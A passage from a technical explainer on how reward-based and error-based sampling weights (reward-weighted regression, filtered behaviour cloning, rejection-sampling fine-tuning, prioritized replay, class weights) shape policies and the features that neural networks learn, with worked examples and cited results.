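| Weights proportional to reward | 25/75 | 46/54 | 25/75 |
| Exponential advantage weights, β = 0.5 | 27/73 | 27/73 | 12/88 |

Exponential weights can also favour a risky action with a lower average reward. In a counterexample from Štrupl and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.67. If each outcome is weighted by 3^reward, the safe action has a weight of 3 and the risky one has an average weight of 3.67, so the agent learns to prefer the worse action. Applying the exponential to the average reward instead gives weights of 3 and 2.08, which restores the right order. Advantage weights are therefore safest when the agent has a good estimate of the average return and does not rely on single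 outcomes.

### Filtering as weights of 0 or 1

Filtered behaviour cloning imitates only the trajectories that succeeded, so each trajectory has a weight of 1 or 0. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) describes the resulting policy as the distribution of actions the old policy took in each state, given that it went on to succeed. By Bayes' rule, this is again π(a|s)·Q(s, a)/V(s), with Q now the probability of success. If two actions succeed 25% and 75% of the time and the agent tries each equally often, a quarter of its successes come from the first and three quarters from the second. The new policy therefore chooses them 25% and 75% of the time, the same split that reward weighting gave with rewards of 1 and 3.

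Russo proved that three quantities are equal in every state:

- the relative improvement from changing the choice of action in that state while following the old policy afterwards;
- the size of the change in the policy, measured by the χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative change in each action's probability;
- the "action-influence", the variance of the success rates across the policy's actions divided by the square of their average.

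In the example, the success rates have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so the action-influence is 0.25 and the agent's success rate rises by 25%, from 0.5 to 0.625. The effect of the offset follows from the same calculation. Rewards of 11 and 13 have the same spread as 1 and 3 but an average six times as high, so the relative improvement is 36 times smaller.

Filtering therefore improves a policy gradually. Russo gives the example of two actions with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505. One round of filtering raises the overall success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which closes 1% of the gap to the best policy. Rare actions also take time to become common. If an agent tries an action once in a thousand attempts and it always works, while everything else works half the time, filtering raises that action's probability only to about 0.2%. The action needs about ten rounds to become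 as likely as all the others together. An action the agent never tries stays at zero probability.

### Choosing a threshold

When returns are not simply success or failure, the filter needs a threshold. Russo describes an alternative that preserves the original goal, which is to scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and keep each trajectory with a probability equal to its return. A threshold can do better or worse than this, depending on its value. In Russo's example, an agent chooses among 100 actions. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5 but usually give returns close to 0 or 1, and one reliably gives around 0.9. Keeping trajectories in proportion to return makes the reliable action 1.8 times as likely as a typical erratic one. With a threshold of 0.8, the reliable action passes about 92% of the time and a typical erratic one about 30%, which makes the reliable action about 3 times as likely.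 With a threshold of 0.99, the reliable action passes about 1.5% of the time and a typical erratic one about 6%, so the filter favours the erratic actions.

Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared a hard filter that kept the top 10% of trajectories with a softer weighting. Their soft method groups trajectories into 20 bins by return and samples bin b with a probability proportional to

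f_b/(f_b + λ) · e^(−(best return − average return of b)/κ)

where f_b is the share of trajectories in the bin, λ is 0.01, and κ is the gap between the best return and the 90th percentile. Suppose the top bin holds 1% of the trajectories and another bin, one κ lower, holds 20%. The method draws from the top bin about 1.4 times as often, so each trajectory in it appears nearly 30 times as often as one in the lower bin. The lower bin still supplies plenty of examples.

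Nguyen and colleagues tested both on nine datasets of simulated walking and hopping robots. The policy was RvS, a network that receives the current state and a target return and outputs an action. They also tried adding a conservative penalty, which trains the network to keep imitating good trajectories when the target is higher than any return in the data. The table gives average scores over ten runs per dataset, on a scale where 100 is expert performance.

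| Training data | RvS | RvS with conservative penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All trajectories equally | 64.6 | 73.1 |
| Soft weighting | 61.7 | 76.5 |
| Top 10% only | 56.5 | 71.8 |

Soft weighting beat the hard filter by about five points with or without the penalty, but it beat equal weighting only with the penalty. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the filter's poor results to the small amount of data it leaves. Another likely reason is that RvS must be trained on a range of returns to learn what its target input means, and the filter removes most of that range. Plain filtered behaviour cloning, which has no target input, averaged 74.0 in earlier results that Nguyen and colleagues quote.

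The comparison also depended on the data. On datasets taken from an agent's whole replay buffer, which contained many poor trajectories, soft weighting with the penalty averaged 67.0, compared with 59.7 for plain filtered cloning. On datasets made up of half expert data, filtered cloning scored slightly higher, at 104.3 compared with 102.9. Discarding 90% of the data does little harm when the remaining 10% is uniformly good. In a medium-sized maze where a simulated four-legged robot earns reward only at the goal, soft weighting without the penalty raised RvS's success rate from 0% to 26% on one dataset and from 1% to 24% on another, averaged over three runs.

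### Convergence

Štrupl and colleagues settled an open question by proving that repeated reward weighting reaches the best possible policy under certain conditions. Rewards must be positive, the initial policy must give every action some chance, and the exact value of every action must be known. The policy must also be free to take any form in each state, which excludes neural networks of limited capacity. The proof covers both finite and continuous states and actions. When the numbers of states and actions are finite, the gap to the best policy eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. Štrupl and colleagues illustrated the convergence in a four-room maze, where the method converged smoothly from 100 random initial policies.

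Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, allow rewards of zero and initial policies that never take some actions. They prove that the method converges to the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy takes. The method cannot improve the policy in states from which the initial policy never receives a reward, so they remove those states from the problem.

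They also give explicit rates. For a single decision with rewards scaled to at most 1, the agent comes within ε of the best reward after at most

log((1 − D)/(D·ε))/log(E)

rounds, rounded up, where D is the initial probability of the best action and E is the ratio of the best reward to the second best. With rewards of 1 and 3 divided by 3, a 50/50 start and ε = 0.01, this guarantees success in 5 rounds. With rewards of 11 and 13 divided by 13, it takes up to 28. A second bound, log(1/D)/ε, holds however close the two rewards are.

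For longer tasks with discounted rewards, the number of rounds is at most proportional to 1/ε^p, and p can be very large. If γ is 0.9 and the best first action is worth at least 0.5 in every state under the initial policy, p is about 66 even with the most favourable setting of the bound's free parameter. A bound this large is almost no use for estimating how long training takes in practice. Brun and Sun point out that training may converge much faster on typical problems, and that slow change keeps training stable.

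These results assume exact updates. With a finite sample, the agent can lose a good action by chance. An action with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 attempts, and if it doesn't appear, a policy fitted exactly to those attempts will never try it.

### The same update in language models

For a language model, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and a trajectory is a complete answer. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the general name for sampling answers, keeping the good ones and fine-tuning on them. STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) has a model write out its reasoning on problems with known answers, then fine-tunes the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. ReST (Gulcehre et al., 2023) scores a batch of generated answers with a reward model and fine-tunes on those above a threshold, and it can raise the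 threshold in later passes.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) expresses this kind of training as a single objective, the sum over positively rewarded answers of

μ(answer)·R(answer)·log π(answer)

where μ is the distribution that produced the answers. If μ is the model's own earlier policy, maximizing this objective is the fitting step of reward-weighted regression. If every kept answer has a reward of 1, it is filtered behaviour cloning.

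Russo points out that in robotics and games, where the environment can be random, a policy that copies successful actions cannot reproduce the luck that helped them, so it visits different states from those in its training data. A language model avoids this mismatch when it writes an answer without outside input, because its next state is just the old text plus the chosen token. If a fitted model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by Δ per answer, its success rate differs from that of the exact success-conditioned policy by at most √(Δ/2). An excess loss of 0.02 therefore changes the success rate by at most ten percentage points.

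Developers often run several rounds, and some restart from the same base model each time. *CUA-Master* (2026), a system for training agents that operate computers, does this and fine-tunes on all the verified trajectories collected so far. Pooling the data makes the policy change even more slowly. If the two actions have success rates of 25% and 75%, and each round has 100 attempts, the first round yields 12.5 and 37.5 successes on average, and the second yields 6.25 and 56.25. Training on the pooled data gives a policy that chooses the actions 17% and 83% of the time, compared with 10% and 90% when training on the second round alone.

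Filtering is also stable, because removing the bad answers puts a limit on the objective. An objective that pushes down the probability of bad answers has no lower limit, since a log-probability can fall forever, and *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* warns that this can ruin a model. But filtering also keeps the model close to the data it has already generated, so the model soon needs new samples to improve further. *Agent Q* (2024) reported that filtered fine-tuning tended to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, particularly on reasoning. *CUA-Master* uses rounds of filtered fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcome a program can verify.

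### Fine-tuning on curated data as reinforcement learning

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, showed that fine-tuning on the answers a filter keeps maximizes a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives the bound as follows. Let R be the reward for an answer, and let u be the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model that wrote it. The expected reward of the model in training is the average of u·R over the reference model's answers. Since u is never less than 1 + log u, this average is at least the average of R·(1 + log u). If R is 0 or 1, maximizing this lower bound means raising the log-probability of the successful answers, which is what filtered fine-tuning does.

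The bound is exact when u = 1 and loosens as the model changes. An answer that has become twice as likely counts as 1.69 in the bound instead of 2, and one ten times as likely counts as 3.3 instead of 10. Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by giving each kept answer an additional weight that depends on how its probability has changed. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested a version in which this weight is u itself, limited to the range 0.2 to 1.8. An answer that has become 50% more likely then counts 1.5 times as much, so training concentrates on successes that have already become more likely.

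Qin and Springenberg report results competitive with more advanced reinforcement-learning algorithms. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), which proposes a rival method, found a smaller benefit when a 1.5-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on rejection-sampled mathematics answers. The average score over five benchmarks was 31.86 with the additional weights and 30.28 without them.

Russo proved that when a model trains on its own fresh successes, the first gradient step points, on average, in the same direction as REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that follows the gradient of expected reward. Later steps on the same answers no longer do, because the model has changed since it generated them.

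*GFT* (2026) shows that fine-tuning on answers written by a person or another model amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for reproducing the answer exactly, multiplied by 1/π, where π is the model's probability of writing that answer. An answer that the model would write once in a thousand attempts gets a multiplier of 1,000. When a model is trained on its own filtered answers instead, unlikely answers are rare in the data and get no such boost, which is one reason to expect self-generated data to change a model less.

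### What these weights imply for features

The convergence proofs treat each state separately, so the weight on one state has no effect on another. In a neural network, all states share the hidden layers, so the weight on each state can affect what those layers learn. The consequences below are deduced from the update rules, not from experiments.

Weighting whole trajectories changes how much each state counts in training, as well as which actions the network learns to copy. Štrupl and colleagues note that when a network cannot fit every state perfectly, reward-weighted regression weights each state in proportion to how often the agent visits it times its value. Suppose half of an agent's trajectories turn left at a fork and 90% of them succeed, while the other half turn right and 10% succeed. If the branches are equally long, each supplies half the states in the raw data, but the left branch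 supplies 90% after the failed trajectories are filtered out. Features useful only on the right branch then receive much less training. Advantage weights on individual actions largely avoid this, because each weight depends on how an action compares with the alternatives in the same state.

In a language model, the equivalent effect is a shift towards easy questions. If a developer samples ten answers to each question and keeps every correct one, a question with nine correct answers contributes nine times as many examples as a question with one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm used in *RM-R1* (2025), instead weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The table shows the sum of the absolute values of these weights.

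| Correct answers out of ten | Total weight under a hard filter | Total weight under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

The filter gives the most weight to questions the model always solves, where it has the least left to learn. At the first step, the updates from those answers cancel out on average, but repeated training on the same ten answers can still teach the model their particular wording. The model also learns any trait that the kept answers share, whether or not it helped them succeed.

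Filtering removes states that never lead to success. If every trajectory that enters a flooded room fails, the network never trains on an image of the room, and a feature for water depth will form only if it is useful elsewhere. A network that already has the feature may keep it, although training on other states can alter it. Prioritized replay would at first sample these failures more often, since an unexpected failure produces a large TD error. Soft weights that never reach zero keep such states in the data but reduce their influence on training.

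A hard filter discards failures, so they provide no signal of their own. Copying a successful action still makes the failed alternatives in the same state less likely, because the probabilities must add up to 1, and so the first step can match REINFORCE without using any failures. But the filter can leave very few examples of the situations in which a simple rule goes wrong. Suppose an agent meets 1,000 green doors, of which 100 hide a pit, and walks through 95% of both kinds. If every trajectory that avoids a pit succeeds, the filter keeps all 900 encounters with safe doors and only 5 with dangerous ones. Dangerous doors fall from 10% of the encounters to about 0.6%, and the network can fit the kept data almost perfectly without a feature that distinguishes them. A value network trained on all 1,000 encounters would get a much stronger training signal to form that feature.

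Training on failures can also teach a model the wrong distinction. *RM-R1* reports a formatting marker in about 30% of one public dataset of preferred and rejected answers. The marker appeared consistently in the rejected answers and never in the preferred ones, so the researchers excluded that part of the data. A model trained to tell good answers from bad could do well on such data just by detecting the marker. A model fine-tuned only on the preferred answers would never encounter the marker in an answer, so this training would not teach it to detect the marker.

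## How sampling weights select features: the linear case

When states share a representation that is too small to hold every feature they need, the training weights can determine which features the network learns. If the readout is linear, we can calculate the outcome exactly.

### The best features for observed returns

Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that makes several predictions from one representation, such as its future reward under several different reward signals. The targets form a table Ψ with a row for each state and a column for each prediction. In Monte Carlo training, the simplest case, the agent uses the returns it has observed as targets. With d features φ(s) for each state and a readout w_t for each prediction, the loss is

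L = Σ_s ξ(s) · Σ_t (φ(s)·w_t − Ψ(s, t))²

where ξ(s) is the probability of sampling state s. Le Lan and colleagues let each state's features take any values, as in a lookup table, so the only restriction is the number of features.

The best d features then span the top d left singular vectors of Ψ, measured in an inner product that multiplies each state's contribution by ξ(s). One can find them in three steps:

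1. Multiply each row of Ψ by √ξ(s).
2. Split the result into its singular vectors, which are independent patterns ranked by strength, and keep the d strongest patterns across states.
3. Divide each state's entry by √ξ(s) to undo the scaling.

The remaining loss is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values. Many sets of features reach this minimum, because the readout can undo any remixing of them. The sampling weights therefore determine what information the representation holds, but not how it is distributed across neurons.

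### Two rooms and one feature

Suppose an agent moves between a kitchen and a cellar and predicts how much food and how many tools it will find. In the kitchen, the targets are 3 for food and 0 for tools. In the cellar, they are 0 and 2. Because the two rooms have no nonzero target in common, a network that can learn only one feature can fit the targets in one room and must predict 0 for both food and tools in the other.

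When the agent samples the kitchen and the cellar equally, learning a kitchen feature leaves a weighted error of 0.5 × 2² = 2 from the cellar, while learning a cellar feature leaves 0.5 × 3² = 4.5 from the kitchen. The network therefore learns the kitchen feature, which leaves less error. If the agent samples the cellar 80% of the time, the network learns the cellar feature instead.

| Weight on kitchen | Weight on cellar | Loss with a kitchen feature | Loss with a cellar feature | Feature learned |
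|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | Kitchen |
| 4/13 | 9/13 | 2.8 | 2.8 | Tie |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 | Cellar |

The learned feature switches when the kitchen's weight w satisfies 9w = 4(1 − w), which gives w = 4/13, or about 31%. Any higher weight produces the same feature as equal weights.

When the network can represent two features, it fits both rooms exactly, and the weights don't affect the final result. This holds only if every weight is positive, as Le Lan and colleagues assume. If a hard filter removes every visit to the kitchen, nothing trains the kitchen feature, however many features the network can represent.

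The switch is abrupt because the two patterns in this example are completely separate. If the cellar also holds some food, so that its targets are 1.2 and 1.6 (still a pattern of size 2), the best single feature is a blend of the two patterns. It responds 1.9 times as strongly in the kitchen as in the cellar with equal weights, and 1.25 times as strongly with weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

Weights can also change the readout while the features stay fixed. Le Lan, Greaves and colleagues (2022), in *A Novel Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithm for Learning Principal Subspaces*, give the best readout for fixed features as

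W = (ΦᵀΞΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀΞΨ

where Φ lists the features of every state and Ξ is a table with the sampling probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the only feature equals 1 in both rooms and a single target is 3 in the kitchen and 2 in the cellar, this formula gives the weighted average of the targets. The prediction is 2.5 with equal weights and 2.2 with weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

These formulas cover weights that depend on the state, but prioritized replay gives each transition its own priority, so two actions in the same state can have different weights. In a table of action values, this means weighting single entries. *Low-Rank Matrix Approximation with Weights or Missing Data is NP-hard* (2010) shows that finding the best features reduces to an ordinary singular value decomposition if each weight is a row factor times a column factor, but is NP-hard for arbitrary weights (no known algorithm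 solves every case efficiently). With arbitrary weights, training can also get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

### Priorities follow the error

In the two-room example, the methods from the preceding sections lead to different features. Suppose the agent starts with equal weights and learns the kitchen feature. Its error is 0 in the kitchen and 2 in the cellar, so prioritized replay moves almost all the sampling to the cellar. Once the kitchen's weight falls below 4/13, the feature starts to change to fit the cellar better, the kitchen's error grows, and some of the sampling moves back to the kitchen.

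With priorities proportional to the error and no importance-sampling correction, the two effects balance at weights of exactly 4/13 and 9/13. The network learns a compromise feature that responds five times as strongly in the kitchen as in the cellar and leaves errors of 0.85 and 1.92. This result follows from Fujimoto and colleagues' equivalence, under which the agent is in effect minimizing the sum of the cubed errors. Milder settings have less effect. With α = 0.6, the feature responds about 9 times as strongly in the kitchen as in the cellar, and with β = 0.4 as well, it responds about 21 times as strongly. Full correction restores the pure kitchen feature. With stale priorities, the feature could swing back and forth.

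Reward-based weights do not respond to the error. If visits to the kitchen earn four times as much reward as visits to the cellar, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the cellar's error stays at 2 however long training continues. If the cellar earns four times as much, the network learns the cellar feature and never returns to the kitchen. (Reward-weighted regression normally fits action probabilities, so this applies its weights to a different loss.)

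When the network has enough capacity for both features, prioritized replay first helps it fit the kitchen, then concentrates on the cellar until that error disappears too. This changes how fast the features form but not which ones the network ends up with. Positive reward weights also lead to both features, but the feature for a room with little reward may take much longer to form.

### Which feature forms first

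The theory of deep linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linear steps between them, describes learning speed more exactly. According to *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), such a network with too few hidden units learns only the strongest singular values of the relation between its inputs and targets, as in the lookup-table case. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that when training starts from small weights, the time the network takes to learn each pattern is inversely proportional to that pattern's singular value.

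For the two rooms, that value is the sampling weight times the size of the pattern. With equal weights it is 1.5 for the kitchen and 1 for the cellar, so the cellar feature takes 1.5 times as long to learn. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the kitchen feature takes 2.7 times as long as the cellar feature. The order of learning changes when the kitchen's weight is 2/5, while the feature that gives the lower final loss changes at 4/13, because speed depends on the size of a pattern and the final loss on its square. If the kitchen's weight is 0.35, a network with room for one feature learns the cellar feature first and later replaces it with the kitchen feature, so an early checkpoint would mislead about which feature the weights select.

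The order also depends on the optimizer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* analyses spectral gradient descent, an idealized version of the Muon optimizer. Spectral gradient descent learns all patterns at the same pace, so it completes the smallest first. In the two-room example, it would complete the cellar feature first regardless of the sampling weights.

### Temporal-difference targets

For TD targets, which include the agent's own prediction for the next state, Le Lan and colleagues (2023) prove that if the features have stopped changing, and none is redundant, they span an invariant subspace of the matrix

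(I − γP)⁻¹GGᵀΞ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- P is the table of transition probabilities under the agent's policy, with the current state as the row and the next state as the column.
- γ is the discount factor and I is the identity matrix. The inverse (I − γP)⁻¹ equals I + γP + γ²P² + …, so its entries are the expected discounted numbers of visits to each state from each starting state. This table is known as the successor representation.
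- G lists the immediate rewards, with a row for each state and a column for each reward signal. An entry of GGᵀ is large if two states pay well under the same signals.
- Ξ holds the sampling probabilities, as before.

The subspace spanned by a set of features is invariant if multiplying any combination of them by the matrix gives another combination of them. For a single feature to span an invariant subspace, it must be an eigenvector, which the matrix only scales.

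The proof starts from the readout that makes its own average update zero, W = (ΦᵀΞ(I − γP)Φ)⁻¹ΦᵀΞG. The features stop moving when

Ξ((I − γP)ΦW − G)Wᵀ = 0

The Ξ at the front cancels because every state has a positive weight. Multiplying by (I − γP)⁻¹ leaves ΦWWᵀ = (I − γP)⁻¹GWᵀ. Since Wᵀ is GᵀΞΦ times an invertible matrix, the right-hand side is (I − γP)⁻¹GGᵀΞΦ times that matrix. The columns of the left-hand side are combinations of the existing features, so the columns of (I − γP)⁻¹GGᵀΞΦ are too. At the resting point, the sampling weights therefore affect the features only through the readout.

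The Monte Carlo features are the top eigenvectors of (I − γP)⁻¹GGᵀ(I − γPᵀ)⁻¹Ξ, which contains the successor representation twice. The two methods can therefore select different features from the same data. Suppose a corridor leads to a lounge, where the agent stays forever. Let γ be 0.5, and let each room have its own reward signal that equals 1 on each step the agent spends there. An agent starting in the corridor makes 1 discounted visit to the corridor and 1 to the lounge, and an agent starting in the lounge makes 0 and 2. The table shows the single feature each method converges to, as a ratio of its values in the two rooms.

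| Sampling weights, corridor/lounge | Monte Carlo feature | TD feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2/0.8 | 0.53 : 1 | 0.57 : 1 |
| 0.5/0.5 | 0.62 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| 0.8/0.2 | 0.81 : 1 | 1 : 0 |

The TD feature depends much more on the weights. In the last row it is zero in the lounge, so the agent predicts no future reward there. The corridor's target comes partly from that prediction, so the agent also no longer predicts the lounge's reward from the corridor. The weighted squared error is 1.6, compared with 0.31 for the Monte Carlo feature. A small weight on one state can therefore worsen predictions in the states that lead to it.

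The values in the TD column come from working through the updates for this small case. There is no general theorem about which features TD settles on under unequal weights. Le Lan and colleagues' stability theorem assumes uniform sampling, a separate reward signal for every state (G = I), a readout that adjusts instantly, and a transition matrix P with only real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors. Under these assumptions, training drifts away from any combination of eigenvectors of P other than those with the d largest eigenvalues. The 1 : 1 feature in the middle row agrees with this result.

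If the eigenvalues are not all real, the features may never settle. For example, if three states follow one another in a fixed cycle and the network has two features, the features rotate indefinitely. Le Lan and colleagues prove that this rotation does not harm later value learning in the example, because the features are equally useful on average at every stage.

Their simulations used 30 random environments with 50 states and three features, and the features learned by TD and Monte Carlo matched the predictions for each method. When P was symmetric, so that each transition was as likely as its reverse, both methods learned the same features, as predicted. These runs also used uniform sampling, so they did not test the effect of sampling weights.

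Tang and Munos (2023) allow unequal sampling in *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, but only in proportion to how often the agent visits each state in the long run. If the process is also reversible, meaning it looks the same run backwards, TD training steadily reduces a weighted measure of the value error. In 100 random environments that were very unlikely to be reversible, the error still tended to fall, though not at every step. This guarantee does not cover prioritized replay, which by design departs from long-run visit frequencies. In the corridor example, the invertibility condition behind the invariant-subspace result also fails for some features once the corridor's weight exceeds 8/9.

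### Why sparse reward gives features little to learn from

In *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, Lyle and Rowland (2021) study how features change during training. Their equations leave out how often the agent samples each state, but Tang and Munos include it. A state's features move in the direction of the readout, at a speed set by the state's sampling weight, its error and the size of the readout. If the readout is close to zero, the features hardly move, whatever the error. For the same error, a readout weight of 0.01 moves a feature a hundredth as far as a weight of 1.

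An agent that rarely receives a reward can easily end up in this position. It can predict values close to zero by shrinking its readout, and its features then stop changing. When a reward finally appears, the TD error first rebuilds the readout, and the features don't change much until that has happened. Oversampling the rewarded transition speeds up both stages. But if the buffer contains no reward at all, reward-based weights cannot single out any transitions, and the TD errors soon shrink towards zero as well.

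Lyle and Rowland found that TD learning can pick up information about the environment even without reward, because each state's target depends on the states that follow it. Monte Carlo agents don't gain this information while learning the same value function. In their analysis of a network with very many fixed readouts, the features turn towards the leading eigenvectors of P. Without reward, however, the features also shrink towards zero, so the representation may collapse.

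Their remedy is to have the agent also predict the returns from randomly generated reward signals, which keeps the features from vanishing. They added this task to Double DQN and tested it on Atari games. The resulting agent generally did well in games with sparse rewards, notably Montezuma's Revenge. The added task also unexpectedly helped in several games with frequent rewards, though training was unstable in Seaquest. The experiments measured scores, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

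### When one feature is enough

Sampling weights can select features only if the network lacks the capacity to represent all of them, and an agent with a single value function needs only one. Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* that this feature can be the value itself, with a readout weight of 1. The error is then zero in every state, whatever the sampling weights. In the two-room example, an agent that had to predict only the total number of useful objects would need one feature, equal to 3 in the kitchen and 2 in the cellar.

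A network that predicts a value for each action needs at most one feature per action. Its last hidden layer may be wide enough to fit many extra predictions as well. In a four-room maze with four actions, Le Lan and colleagues pretrained a network on 40 reward signals, which makes 160 action values per state. The last hidden layer had 256 units, so by the linear theory it could fit all 160 values.

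Real agents can run short of capacity sooner than this count suggests. Lyle and Rowland note that an agent has to represent a series of value functions as its estimates change, not just the final one. A network's earlier layers also limit which features can form, a constraint that a lookup table doesn't have.

Sampling weights matter more when a system makes more predictions, because it then has more patterns to represent with a limited number of features. Bellemare and colleagues show that when an agent must predict many value functions from few features, the best features are the principal components of that set of functions. Tang and Munos tested random reward signals in environments with 30 states and two features, and eight signals were enough for the representation to capture most of the transition structure that two features can represent. On 15 Atari games, the same task gave only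 a marginal improvement over a well-tuned DQN.

### Networks that are not linear

A network with non-linear units can represent more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features and reconstruct it. A linear network kept only the most important features, one per dimension. A network with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, did the same when features were often active. When features were rarely active, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

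*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) explains the allocation by how much the loss falls when a feature gets slightly more room. Many features get either a full dimension or nothing, and features share dimensions only when extra room would be equally valuable to each. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which features a network drops depends on its width and on properties of the data, including how often each feature is active. Oversampling a rare state therefore makes its features count for more in the loss, but it also makes them active more often and so harder to store alongside others.

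Sparse reward need not stop a ReLU network from learning either. In *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse an artificial task in which only the last stage of each episode gives a reward. They start with pairs of hidden units whose contributions cancel, so every prediction is zero. The readout weights are not zero, so the features can change from the first informative update. In that update, training both the hidden layer and the readout produces a response to the useful signal that is 2(d + 1) times as large as the response from training the readout alone, where d is the number of input dimensions.

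The last stage then supplies targets to the stage before it, even while its own predictions are still inaccurate. The signal weakens quickly as it passes back through the stages. In the smallest case the analysis covers, with four input dimensions, the part of the optimal value that depends on the observation shrinks at least 96-fold with each stage. Li and colleagues give every stage its own network, so stages do not compete for network capacity. A stage's share of the training batch determines its effective learning rate, so a stage that supplies 10% of the batch learns at a fifth of the rate of one that supplies 50%.

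## Reweighting in classifiers: the features or only the last layer

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. The correct answers in its training data stay the same, while an agent's targets change as it learns. An agent's training weights also affect its behavior and therefore the data it collects, which doesn't happen with a classifier. Researchers can also run a simple test on a classifier by freezing its hidden layers and training a new last layer on top of them. If the new last layer removes a weakness, the features already contained the necessary information.

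The weights in these experiments depend on an example's class, group or current error, not on reward. The results should still partly carry over. Filtered behaviour cloning is classification with states as inputs and actions as labels, and it uses the same loss. Fixed class weights resemble reward weights, and error-based weights resemble the priorities in prioritized replay. Value learning is less similar, because a value network fits numbers instead of labels.

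### Data density and learning speed

Networks trained by gradient descent usually fit the broad outline of a function before its fine detail. In *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020) worked out how this depends on how much training data each region of the input space has. For inputs on a circle, they proved that learning a wave of frequency κ takes a number of steps at most proportional to κ²/p, ignoring logarithmic factors, where p is the lowest data density on the circle.

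Their experiments suggest that the same rule applies in each region, using that region's own density. They trained a two-layer network on a circle divided into three regions with data densities in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, and the learning speeds came out in the ratio 1 : 1.96 : 3.89. Doubling the density roughly halves the learning time. Because doubling the frequency quadruples the learning time, at any point in training the network has fitted frequencies about twice as high in a region with four times the data density.

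On a sphere, density had a somewhat weaker effect. When one half was two, three or four times as dense as the other, the network learned the denser half 1.76, 2.45 or 2.99 times as fast. Basri and colleagues suspect that the sphere experiments were sensitive to which points they sampled. They conjecture that learning time is proportional to κ^d/p for inputs with d coordinates, but have proved it only for the circle.

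In reweighted training, the sampling weight acts like data density. If an agent samples one part of its buffer four times as often, it should learn a given pattern there about four times as fast, but it will also fit the noise there sooner. In one example from Basri and colleagues, the network needed 40 epochs (passes through the training data) to learn the broad outline of a function in a sparse region, and by then it had fitted most of the fine detail in the dense region. If that detail is noise, training long enough to learn the outline in the sparse region means overfitting the dense one.

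The proof relies on the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical model of very wide networks in which training barely changes the hidden features, so the proof describes how fast the output fits the data, not how fast new features form. The deep linear networks discussed in the preceding section do form features, and their learning time is also inversely proportional to the sampling weight.

### Class weights that fade

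Learning faster at first does not always change the final result. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They multiplied the losses of the two classes by different weights, in 17 ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. After 1,000 epochs of training, they counted how many test images each network labelled as dogs.

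Early in training, the count followed the weights. After enough epochs, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. A large change in weighting made about as little difference as a new random start. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label of a given test image, compared with 78% of networks that had the same weighting but different random starts. The 82% is slightly inflated because each weighting's label was a majority vote over nine runs.

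The effect of weighting can take much longer to fade than a normal training run lasts, so it can still be strong when training stops. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognize whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs that it labelled as paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to settle, while developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four.

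Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain why the effect fades. The usual classification loss on a correctly classified example is roughly e^(−m), where m is the margin, the lead of the right class's score over the wrong one's. Multiplying the loss by a weight w gives

w·e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

so the weight has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln w. Even a weight of 256 reduces it by only 5.5. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower the loss further just by scaling up its parameters. The margins then grow without limit, and a fixed reduction of 5.5 matters less and less.

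Suppose a classifier separates a cat at position 0 from a dog at position 1 using the score a·x − b, and the dog's loss is multiplied by 256. For a given a, the loss is lowest when the boundary between the classes is at 1/2 − ln(256)/(2a). With a = 10, the boundary is at 0.22, closer to the cat. With a = 100, it is at 0.47, and as a grows it approaches 0.5, where it would be without reweighting.

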